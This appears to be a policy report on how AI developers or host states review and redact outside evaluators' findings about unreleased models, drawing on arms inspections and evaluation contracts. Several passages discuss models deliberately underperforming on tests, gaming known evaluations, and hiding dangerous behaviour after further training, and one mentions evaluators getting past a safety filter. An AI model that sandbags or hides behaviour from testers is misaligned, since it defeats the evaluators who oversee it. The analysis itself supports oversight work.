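# Host review and redaction of outside evaluators' findings on AI models

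## Why a host reads an evaluator's findings before they leave

In a hosted evaluation, an outside examiner (the evaluator) tests an AI model on premises controlled by the model's owner (the host), which is a company or a state. The evaluator works at a secure site, a room or computer system from which nothing leaves without the host's permission. The evaluator gives the model questions and tasks there, or inspects the host's records of how it trained and tested the model. The evaluator never takes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power could run the model. The evaluator does hope to leave with a report, and the host usually wants to read it first, in a step called the release review.

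Companies do not always insist on such an arrangement. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes how the British government's AI Security Institute tests companies' models before their public release and protects the companies' secrets on its own systems. Institute staff see only what their role requires, and code names stand in for each company and each round of testing. A company may reasonably accept that from a friendly government. A state has much less reason to trust a rival's computers or promises about them, so it will want the evaluator to work on the state's own premises and will want to see any findings before they leave.

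### What each party wants

The host fears for its secrets, and a thorough evaluation requires access that could reveal many of them. The AI Security Institute listed what it needs for a high-quality test: a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and the means to train the model further. It also asked for regular talks with the staff who know the model best and for the results of the company's internal tests. Any of this would be useful to a competitor. Even a well-meaning evaluator can reveal some of it in a report, since describing how it got the best performance out of a model also shows others how to do it.

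Such a leak could matter by shortening the American lead over China. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) granted some truth to the objection that Chinese researchers will eventually discover most American technical secrets themselves, but argued that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. A Chinese host also has reason to be cautious. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported the view of former American officials that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If so, evaluators who visit to examine a model would give Washington even more insight.

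A host may also have a less respectable motive, which is to hide findings that would embarrass it or show that it has broken a promise. A paragraph on a model's dangerous abilities can contain both a real secret and bad news for the host, and when the host removes it, outside readers cannot tell which was the reason. Most of the distrust of release review comes from this overlap.

The evaluator needs a true report with enough evidence to persuade someone who was not there. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that knows the test questions can prepare the model for them. The AI Security Institute wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests, and it was still working out how much to tell them without revealing its full methodology. The problem is worse at a secure site, where the host runs the computers and can, in principle, watch all the testing.

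The evaluator's government, meaning the state that sent the evaluator or relies on the findings, must decide whether to believe a document that its rival has already read and perhaps cut. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered why countries might want to evaluate each other's models, for instance to make sure that capabilities are advancing slowly. They named the main difficulties as testing the correct model, keeping the process secure for both sides and making the tests effective. Release review helps with security but can easily undermine the other two. The government needs the details that identify the model version to tell what the evaluator tested, and the prompts and number of attempts to tell how hard the evaluator tried. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a developer's reports about its own model provide very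 little confidence on their own, and a heavily cut report from an outside evaluator may not provide much more.

A foreign government can often assess a model already on the market just by using it, so the question of host review rarely comes up. Scher and Thiergart note that outsiders can gauge the level of a deployed system by interacting with it, but that a system a developer keeps secret and uses only internally is harder to monitor. Hosted evaluation is therefore most useful for unreleased models, which also have the most valuable secrets.

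### Reporting, publishing and correcting

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model completed 14 of 20 tasks in a test of hacking skill. The evaluator can report the figure in confidence to its own government, publish it, or ask the host to check the draft for factual errors. The host might answer that three of the failures happened because a server was down. People often call all of this "review". Confusing these steps is harmful because a host with a fair claim to check the facts may also gain a veto over what a foreign government learns.

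When a company deals with a friendly government, its case for control is strongest for published findings, because a published detail reaches every competitor and the company cannot take it back. The government can receive a fuller version under a promise of confidentiality. Between rival states, the evaluator's government is the reader from whom the host most wants to keep its secrets, so an agreement between them cannot simply copy the usual compromise of telling the government everything and the public a little.

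Correcting errors is a separate reason for review. The host knows its own systems better than an outside evaluator does, so it can catch mistakes such as a wrong model version. But the host may only offer evidence of a mistake. It has no right to remove a true statement, and the evaluator can consider the host's objection and still keep the sentence.

An evaluator's government may also have reasons to keep a finding from the host. The AI Security Institute reports its results to the developer before a model's release so that the developer can act on them, but it was still working out how to disclose findings that might bear on national security. Under release review, the government cannot keep such a finding from the host, because the host reads everything before it leaves.

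A host can control what leaves at several points. Pre-clearance is an agreement, made before the tests, on what kinds of result may leave. A pass/fail result shows only whether a measured value met an agreed threshold. An information barrier can produce this kind of result, using equipment that processes secret data and releases only the agreed answer. An aggregated result gives a total, an average or a range instead of individual test records. Redaction removes words, numbers or evidence from a report before its release.

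These forms of control differ in timing as much as in content. During pre-clearance, the host has not seen the findings, so it cannot easily write a rule to hide a particular embarrassing one, though its own internal tests may have told it what to expect. When it redacts, it knows exactly what it is removing. The same missing number is therefore more suspicious in a redacted report than in one where both sides agreed beforehand to leave it out.

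### How far rival states have got

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of discussions on AI safety. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September they set up a formal dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, which was to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match closely. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents.

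Testing came up in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent instead stressed an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. None of these accounts mentions an evaluator from one country testing a model inside the other. A secret visit is possible, but there is no public record of one.

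Exchanging best practices is a much smaller step than opening a secure site. Two governments can compare testing methods without either showing the other a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, proposed such an exchange on tests for abilities such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading human control. Diplomacy starts here partly because, as RAND reasoned, cooperation on nontechnical matters, such as frameworks for managing risk, is less likely to help the other side build better AI. A hosted evaluation is among the kinds of cooperation most likely to do so. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that even the talks are vulnerable to concerns over intent, access, verification and security.

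*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how the two countries could turn shared goals into claims that each can check. Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper together, and it came out days after the Shenzhen summit. It finds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and concludes that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will need further research and testing.

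Cooperation is easier between parties on friendly terms. The AI Security Institute had already begun joint testing with its American counterpart by the time of its account. But commercial rivalry alone can hinder cooperation. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's models. The models involved were already open to the public.

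### What the substitutes can teach

Without direct experience to draw on, negotiators of a hosted evaluation between rivals must borrow from three other settings: AI companies' dealings with outside evaluators, arms inspections, and the secure data centres where researchers analyse confidential statistics. Each is similar to a hosted evaluation in one respect but a misleading guide in another.

The companies' experience is with AI models themselves, so it shows what an evaluator needs to see, how long the work takes, and how far both sides can agree on a report's outline in advance. The AI Security Institute writes and approves a draft of its report, including the headline statements it expects to make, before it receives the model. That is encouraging for pre-clearance. But the testers can't settle the final prompts and settings until they have the model. A quick automated test takes one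 to two weeks, including the report, and a surprising result leads to deeper tests that can take several more weeks, so no list agreed beforehand will cover everything the testers find.

The relationship between a company and an evaluator differs from the one between two rival states. A company and an evaluator can sign a contract that a court will enforce, and the company often has something to gain from a good report, such as public confidence in its product. No court can compel either of two rival states to release findings. States are also far more capable of deceit, so Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to subvert verification will come from well-resourced state actors.

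Arms inspections are a better guide on this point, because the parties really were adversaries. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) collects the precedents. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors counted, for example, the re-entry vehicles (the parts that carry warheads) on deployed missiles. The earlier START I went further and allowed continuous monitoring of certain facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts numbered, tamper-evident seals on nuclear material, and chemical weapons inspectors can arrive at short notice if they suspect a breach. States have let rivals into some of their most sensitive places, usually for narrow and highly structured tasks. Wasil and colleagues imagine something similar for AI developers, in which inspectors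 could confirm that no forbidden training is under way without seeing exactly what the computers are working on.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method exists for detecting harmful outcomes from AI before they happen that is comparable to the methods used in missile inspections. The paper gives the example of the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside but had different warheads. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors had to tell them apart. They could find a way to do so because the difference was physical and trained experts could check the measurement against an objective standard.

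A warhead count is still meaningful when everything about the missile's design is redacted. But the reliability of a finding that a model cannot help with some dangerous task depends on how skilfully the evaluator prompted the model and whether the model deliberately underperformed. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule out deliberate underperformance in sufficiently advanced systems. Readers need the details of the evaluation to judge such a finding, and these are what a host is most inclined to cut in release review. The same amount of secrecy therefore probably reduces credibility more in an AI evaluation than it did in arms control.

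Some researchers are more hopeful about the nuclear comparison. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Mauricio Baker's argument that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable challenges of verification would shrink to levels that nuclear arms control managed successfully. That seems plausible for counting chips but is harder to accept for judging what a model can do. The paper also cautions that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

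The practice of checking findings before they leave comes from secure data centres for statistics. Statistical offices let approved researchers work on confidential records about people and firms, and staff inspect each table before a researcher may take it away, because a total for a very small group can reveal one person's income. Test scores can reveal individual results in the same way. The staff normally have no stake in the researcher's conclusion and are guarding other people's secrets, whereas an AI host reviews findings about itself. Another researcher can also apply for the same statistical records and repeat a doubtful analysis, but a second evaluator can enter a rival's secure site only if the host agrees to another visit.

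## Sorting what must stay inside from what must be reported

Before an evaluator arrives, the host and the evaluator's government need to agree on a list of the information that must not leave the secure site and the information that the report must include. Without the second half of the list, a host can make one reasonable redaction after another until the report has no evidence left.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe each party as having one set of information that it wants to keep private and another that it needs from the other party. A privacy problem arises when one party needs something the other wants to keep private, and the problem is mutual when this is true in both directions. In a hosted evaluation between states, the evaluator's government is a third party, so a further distinction is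 needed between what the evaluator may see inside and what the report may include. A host might show an evaluator much that it would never let a rival government read, but the evaluator will remember some of it even if the report leaves it out.

Governments already write lists like this for their own secrets. American classification guides specify which facts about a programme are secret and at what level. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a senior official must personally approve each guide in writing, and the staff who apply it need no authority to classify anything new. The same division would suit a release review. The host's reviewer would check a draft against the agreed entries and could not add a category after reading an unwelcome finding.

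Two other rules in the order are worth copying. An official who classifies a fact must be able to identify or describe the damage that releasing it would cause, and nobody may classify a fact to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. Neither rule binds a foreign host, and a host acting in bad faith can always describe some damage. But if the host has to state a reason, the evaluator can at least dispute it.

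The information a host must protect and the information a report must include conflict less often than one might expect. For example, the report has to identify the model version, but a host may fear that a precise description would reveal how it built the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an arbitrary identifier that only distinguishes one version from another. The report also needs to state whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the evaluator made at each task, and what access the evaluator requested but did not get, none of which reveals much about how the model works.

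### The host's secrets

The weights are probably the most valuable thing at the secure site, and they are also the least likely to leave in a report. Take a model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. This is a realistic size: Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, studied openly available models with up to 1.6 trillion. If the host stores each parameter in 8 bits, the weights hold

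10^12 × 8 = 8 × 10^12 bits.

A 50-page report has about 150,000 characters. At 8 bits a character, it holds

150,000 × 8 = 1.2 × 10^6 bits.

The weights take up 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte, so an evaluator would have to send out about 6.7 million reports, containing nothing except encoded weights, to carry the model away. Raw test records are bulkier, but even 10,000 transcripts of 100,000 characters each would hold only a thousandth of the weights. A portable drive, however, can hold all the weights. The host therefore has to protect them by controlling drives, network connections and access to the machines, and reading reports adds almost no protection.

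Release review can protect facts and methods because they are short enough to be disclosed in a report. Bucknall and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a published technique for speeding up one of the main calculations inside a language model, had a claimed speed-up of 7.6 times. An engineer could get the gist of such an idea from a page or two. Evaluators have little reason to describe a training method except to explain a result, since knowing how the host trained a model helps explain its behaviour. The report can usually describe the behaviour without that explanation.

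The information a host wants withheld can be a single number. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used only a public interface to work out the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which is the length of the list of numbers the model uses to represent text internally. Width is a clue to total size. OpenAI confirmed the figure and asked the researchers not to publish it, and they left it out. They did publish the widths of three older models that OpenAI had retired. The withheld number contained very little information. The LLaMA models mentioned in the paper came in four widths, and two bits are enough to specify one of the four.

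In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published their own estimate of the omitted figure for gpt-3.5-turbo, about 4096, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. A host gains nothing by removing a fact that outsiders can find for themselves, so it should take an entry off the list once the fact is public.

Raw reasoning text is what a model writes while working through a problem, before it gives its answer. A competitor could use large amounts of it to train an imitation, and it may also contain dangerous details or mention the host's instructions to the model. But evaluators need it more than almost anything else, because it helps them tell whether a model was unable to do a task or declined to, and it may show signs of deliberate underperformance. The host and the evaluators could reasonably agree on how much of it the report can quote. A few short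 excerpts would be of little use for training an imitation, but they could be the most persuasive evidence in the report.

When an evaluator finds a weakness in a safeguard, the danger lies mostly in revealing how to exploit it. A report can state that the evaluator got past a filter in 30 of 100 attempts without explaining how. The method should also have a date for release, since the weakness matters much less after the host has repaired it. The US executive order on classified information requires officials to set a date or event for release when they first classify something, and the list of what must stay inside could name the repair as that event.

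The two governments should find it easiest to agree on withholding dangerous technical content, such as the steps for making a pathogen more harmful, because neither wants it to spread. The report can omit the model's answers and instead give qualified experts' judgement of whether those answers were correct and useful. The evaluator's government must then trust those experts, so it will want some of its own among them.

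The hardest class of finding to sort is the model's capability level. A yes-or-no answer on whether a model can find unknown flaws in power grid software may be the most sensitive information the host holds. The American order allows officials to classify the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, and a Chinese host would presumably take a similar view of its own models. Companies also treat this information as sensitive. METR, which tests AI models for developers and governments, puts the capabilities of unreleased models in the most restricted of its six confidentiality levels, along with the timing of the tests and the developer's name.

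Sorting does not help when the fact the host most wants to keep secret is the one the evaluator came to learn. If the host will not release it in any form, the visit is pointless. The parties can still bargain over how precise the answer should be. For instance, the evaluator could report that the model fell below an agreed threshold instead of giving its score, although a series of yes/no answers at different thresholds could reveal the score anyway. A state that has exaggerated its progress may be just as anxious to hide a low score as other hosts are to hide a high one.

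### How harmless facts combine

A reviewer who checks a draft line by line can approve every line and still disclose a secret. American classification rules address this by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

Li estimates the size of a secret model from its answers to 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. A model cannot work out such facts by reasoning and has to store them, so a model that knows more of them probably has more parameters. Li fitted the relationship on 93 models of known size. The estimates are accurate only to within about a factor of three, so an estimate of one trillion parameters means between about 330 billion and 3 trillion. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*,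 gets lower bounds on size from how well a model predicts the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Nobody would redact the fact that a model can complete a line of Lewis Carroll, but developers do keep the size secret. Nikolić suggests that they have a commercial motive, because outsiders could use the size to work out what a model costs to run.

An evaluation report could leak in the same way through its appendices. Suppose the methods section states that the model produced 20 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in ten hours, and the site description lists eight chips. A reader can calculate that each chip produced about 69 tokens per second. A reader who knows something about the chip can then start to estimate the model's size. Li notes that estimates from speed and price can be wrong by a factor of two or more, because they depend on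 how the operator has set up the hardware. A second estimate from the test scores would help to narrow the range.

Omissions can also reveal information. METR warns its staff against confirming that they lack access to something, since this "reveals information by exclusion". If an evaluator normally reports on ten kinds of risk and its report on one model covers nine, readers will wonder about the tenth. The list should specify how the report will mention a subject that the host has put off limits, preferably with the same wording every time.

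The reviewer has to read the draft as a whole and compare it with what is already public, including earlier reports on the same model, where subtracting one total from another may expose a single result. This gives the host a legitimate argument for redaction, but one that is very easy to abuse, because almost any fact might reveal something when combined with another. A sensible rule would require the host to name the facts that combine and the conclusion they lead to, and then to remove only as many facts as necessary to block that conclusion. In the example above, deleting the number of chips would be enough, and the report would lose nothing its readers need. The rule is awkward when the evaluator has not yet drawn the conclusion, because the host must then disclose it to the evaluator to justify the deletion.

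### Deeper access makes more of the report sensitive

The necessary length of the list depends on what evaluators can see. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues sort access to a model into three depths. With black-box access, evaluators can put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the internal states. The paper defines three access levels by combining these depths with the amount of information the developer discloses and the time allowed.

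| Access level | What the evaluator can do | What the host discloses | What a report could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, with and without safeguards, and read its reasoning text | The model's standing instructions, the dangerous topics in its training data, the design of its safeguards | Reasoning text, dangerous answers, gaps in the safeguards |
| AL2 | Also train the model further and see word probabilities | Also tool configurations, settings for generating answers, the methods of internal tests | Also the model's width and similar design details, ways of bypassing the safeguards |
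| AL3 | Also inspect and change internal states, and test the safety filters directly | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, the thresholds of the filters | Also methods of selecting data, hazardous transcripts, details that help someone rebuild parts of the model |

Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes results more accurate and gives governments and the public more confidence in them. The claim about accuracy is convincing, but the gain in confidence depends on how much of the evidence can leave the host. At AL1, the evidence is mostly questions and answers, which a report can describe fairly freely. At AL3, an evaluator might conclude from a model's internal states that it was underperforming on purpose, but the proof would be the material the host most wants to protect. The evaluator would know more than it would at AL1 but might be able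 to show its government less. A government choosing between levels should consider what the evaluator could report at each, as well as what it could learn.

The taxonomy is designed for companies and their evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think that AL2 is within reach for the leading companies and that existing safeguards, including non-disclosure agreements, can manage most of the remaining risk. A non-disclosure agreement is much less useful to a state whose secrets have reached a rival government. Charnock and colleagues also knew of no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model, so a first visit between rivals is more likely to begin at AL1. They suggest redacting sensitive information that is "not core to evaluation results", which is a good principle provided both sides agree on what counts as core before there are any results.

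### The evaluator's secrets

The evaluator also has information to protect, mainly its test questions, methods and scoring rules. Bucknall and colleagues compare AI testing with the Volkswagen scandal. The company's cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. This was possible because the software's makers knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would not even need to detect the test, since it usually knows when testing takes place and controls the system throughout.

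The AI Security Institute wants companies to promise not to log the tests, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify such a promise, so it may offer little protection. When the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing reasoning, tested OpenAI's o3 model, they held back their fully private questions and used a "semi-private" set whose exposure would do less harm. A visiting evaluator should probably do the same, treating any question it uses at the secure site as no longer secret and keeping similar ones at home for the next visit.

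Some tests may be too secret to take abroad. In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered American agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". If American companies may not see everything, the United States would be very unlikely to run the same tests on a Chinese computer. Its evaluators would have to bring less sensitive tests, which would weaken their findings.

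Release review creates a further leak, because the host could learn how to prepare for the next visit from a draft that fully describes the methods. Evaluators could instead refer to test questions by number, and officials at home could look them up. But the host's reviewers cannot easily clear what they do not understand, and a column of unexplained numbers could easily hide a message. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on a short format.

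Secrecy about methods can also make the evaluation less effective. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who felt, after an outside audit of one of the company's models, that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that the host can give much of that help without seeing the tests, by providing more access and information. This seems better when the host and evaluator are rivals, because the evaluator would find it hard to tell an offer to help design the tests from an attempt to learn their design.

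### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

A host that worries about visiting experts, and about equipment it does not fully understand, can point to UNSCOM, the special commission that the UN Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom national governments lent and paid for. Iraq hid much from the inspectors, including a biological weapons programme whose extent it concealed until 1995, so they began to study its methods of concealment. This led them to the security services that guarded both the weapons and Saddam Hussein.

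According to Time, inspectors at first carried scanners in their backpacks to pick up the communications of Iraqi security units. The United States later confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, American officials reportedly gave UNSCOM's leaders the part of the recordings that was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, and press reports said that information from the intercepts helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported that officials called the intelligence a by-product of the inspectors' mission.

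A more serious allegation followed in March 1999. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarised a *Washington Post* investigation into equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. In 1996, American technicians had reportedly hidden antennas in the equipment, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but insisted that everything it did was to support UNSCOM.

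Iraq had already stopped the inspections in 1998, so these disclosures do not explain its refusal to cooperate. But they badly damaged UNSCOM, and its chairman, his predecessor and the UN Secretary-General all feared that the charges would hamper verification of future arms agreements. The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999) recommended that the relationship with intelligence agencies be "one-way only", meaning that agencies could give inspectors information but get none back. The United Nations (2000) then planned to staff the successor body mostly with its own employees, who may not take instructions from any government.

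The UNSCOM case gives hosts good reason to be suspicious of evaluators, but it is a weak argument for reviewing their reports. The intercepted messages left Iraq through antennas and recordings, so censoring every page UNSCOM wrote would not have stopped them. A host that wants to prevent such leaks would inspect the evaluator's equipment or supply its own. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that both sides vet any device that monitors AI chips.

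The UN's remedies would be difficult to copy. A rule that information may flow only towards the inspectors makes sense for an international body, but a government's evaluator is there to report back to that government. The list can still limit how the findings are used, for example by letting the evaluator's government judge the model's safety with them but not plan cyberattacks, though the host would have little means of checking. The host would also notice the National Security Agency's role in American testing. The agency intercepts foreign communications for the United States, and under the June 2026 order its director decides which American models are capable enough to need special handling.

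## Agreeing before the visit who has the last word

A list of what must stay with the host and what the report must include will not settle every dispute over a particular sentence, so the host and the evaluator's government also need to agree before the visit on who decides. At that point the evaluator can still refuse to come. Once the tests are over, the draft is on the host's computers and the evaluator has little left to bargain with.

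### From a veto to no control

The strictest condition a host can set is that evaluators release nothing without its written approval. Anthropic had this right over METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of the company's own account of the risks from its models. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes to wording and method after hearing the company's comments and kept all their conclusions.

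In theory, a host with a veto risks the least, so it may be willing to show more. The evaluator may accept a veto on a first visit because the alternative is to see nothing. But a veto weakens even the reports that the host leaves alone. Suppose evaluators make ten visits and find something alarming on four of them, and the hosts veto three of the four alarming reports. Readers see seven reports, one of them alarming, and conclude that 14% of visits find something alarming, when the true figure is 40%. Readers who suspect what happened will discount the six favourable reports too. The evaluator's government is harder to mislead than the public, because it knows how many visits took place and will notice that three reports are missing.

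A less restrictive arrangement lets the host remove confidential facts but gives it no say over the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on roughly these terms. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This arrangement is nearly as safe for the host as a veto, and much better for the evaluator because nobody can suppress an unfavourable conclusion or make it favourable.

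Readers still have to take the conclusion on trust. METR noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and this is the kind of evidence readers would most want to see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that the science of how AI might escape human control is too young for safety standards to rest on opaque judgment. This objection seems right for the public, but somewhat weaker for a government that chose the evaluator and can privately ask them how confident they are.

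If the host has only a right to comment, it reads the draft and points out errors and secrets, and the evaluator decides what to change. This works well for factual errors but less well for secrets, because the evaluator may not recognise a secret and has no commercial or military reason to protect it. The evaluator still has some reason to follow the host's comments, since the host decides whether there will be another visit.

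Advance notice gives the host even less say. In a pilot that led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent companies a courtesy draft a week before publication, expressly as notice and not for approval. Some supporting details had already been removed by then. A week gives a company time to prepare a response or warn its staff. Companies can tolerate this partly because evaluators such as METR have strict confidentiality rules of their own, which a rival state would not rely on.

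The loosest arrangement lets evaluators publish freely, without anyone's permission, once the model is public. The host gives up little, because anyone can then run similar tests. But the findings come too late to influence the release, and if the host never releases the model, the evaluator can never publish.

Between rival states, the host will refuse an agreement that only entitles it to be notified of the findings, and the evaluator's government should refuse to give the host a veto over them. The realistic compromise is to let the host remove facts on an agreed list and comment on everything else.

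### What OpenAI's contracts could stop

A contract can give the host far more control than a general description of it suggests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. OpenAI explained that non-disclosure agreements make it possible to share non-public information, and that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts probably come from more than one contract, because some use the term "supplier" for the tester and another uses "researcher" and "receiving party", so a given tester may not have agreed to all the quoted terms.

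One excerpt defines confidential information as anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the tester receives or comes across while doing the work. The definition also covers the tester's own work product and the terms of the contract. It excludes facts that are already public, that the tester already had, or that the tester rightfully got from someone else. Unlike the American rules on classified information, it does not require that disclosure be likely to cause damage. An engineer's remark that the company skipped a safety test would be confidential. So would the existence of the approval requirement, which readers need to know about to judge the report, although OpenAI has since made it public.

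Another excerpt extends confidentiality to everything an unreleased model produces and everything a tester creates or discovers by using one. Suppose again that a model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks. If the model is unreleased, that result is OpenAI's confidential information, even though no one could learn from it how OpenAI built the model. The clause would also cover the transcripts and perhaps a new testing technique that the evaluator developed during the tests.

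The definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots" that the public does not have on the planned publication date. Companies often train a model further after outsiders have tested it. If OpenAI released only the later version, the tested snapshot would remain unreleased, possibly permanently. The clause could therefore stop an evaluator from publishing one of the most useful kinds of finding, that an early snapshot behaved dangerously and that further training removed the behaviour or only taught the model to hide it.

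Testers may use their work for non-commercial research, but they must submit it to OpenAI for approval in writing before "any publication or disclosure". Disclosure would include even a confidential briefing, which matters a great deal to a government. The published wording sets no deadline and lists no grounds for refusal, so OpenAI could block any finding by refusing approval or by not answering.

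Another excerpt ends the duty of secrecy two years after the information is disclosed. The period appears to run separately for each fact, from the day the tester learned it. Two years is a long time in AI. For example, OpenAI's leading model changed from o3 to GPT-5 within 2025. A test score kept secret for two years is still useful to someone studying trends, but not to a government deciding how to respond to the model.

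Trade secrets are exempt from the two-year limit and stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can prolong the protection by continuing to guard the information, so a training method that explains why a model deceives its testers could stay unpublished indefinitely. An old score would be harder to keep confidential as a trade secret, because the weaknesses of a retired model have little commercial value.

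The same excerpt permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the tester tries to limit them and lets the company take part in the proceedings. This exception is sensible when both parties are subject to the same courts. But a rival state could pass a law requiring its evaluators to reveal everything, so a host state would want the exception removed.

If one contract contained all these clauses, and the two-year limit also ended the need for approval, it would treat four possible findings as follows.

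| Finding | Before the model's release | After the release | Two years after the tester learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score from an early snapshot that never comes out | Needs approval | Needs approval | Probably free |
| A score from the version that the company later releases | Needs approval | Needs approval, but the tester can repeat the test on the public model and publish that result | Probably free |
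| A training method that explains a failure | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval while it is a trade secret |
| An employee's remark that the company skipped a test | Needs approval | Needs approval | Probably free |

OpenAI has used these powers less harshly than the wording allows. METR and the security firm Irregular published assessments of GPT-5 after OpenAI's review, and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, published an assessment of the earlier o1 model. But all three relied on OpenAI's goodwill, and an agreement between rivals has to work even when there is no goodwill between them.

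### Terms the companies reported in 2025

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, surveyed AI companies on which publication terms had applied to their outside evaluators. Companies could choose several answers. OpenAI reported that evaluators may publish without approval if they independently test the released model, but that they need prior approval to publish results from before release. It also published agreed excerpts in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models, and had the final say over their content. In some cases it wrote its own summary of the findings and showed it to the evaluator before release.

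The Chinese company Zhipu AI chose four answers, ranging from letting evaluators publish freely after release to publishing the findings itself after possible redactions. One was a promise to reproduce an independent report in full, without redactions. Zhipu AI preferred not to name its evaluators, so outsiders could not ask them which terms had applied. The American company xAI reported that it had commissioned no outside testing of the model in question.

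A later survey by the Future of Life Institute the same year covered eight companies. Anthropic and xAI, which had by then commissioned outside tests, reported that evaluators may publish after company review or possible redaction. OpenAI's answers had hardly changed. Google DeepMind's evaluators chose their own methods but handed over their analyses and raw data, and the company's own experts then rated the severity of any harm and wrote the reports. This arguably gives the company more control than a veto would, since the evaluators do not write the report. The survey had no information on terms for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

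Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) reported the loosest terms, allowing evaluators to publish freely after release. It named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is subordinate to a government ministry, as an evaluator. The company's permission may not give the academy much freedom if the ministry also has a say over what it publishes.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and the most common answer, "company review or possible redaction", is vague. It could mean that the company corrects errors, removes secrets or blocks the report. OpenAI chose that answer for work that needs its prior approval. If a host says it only wants to "review" a report, a negotiator should ask what happens if the evaluator disagrees.

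### What Anthropic and OpenAI sought in 2026

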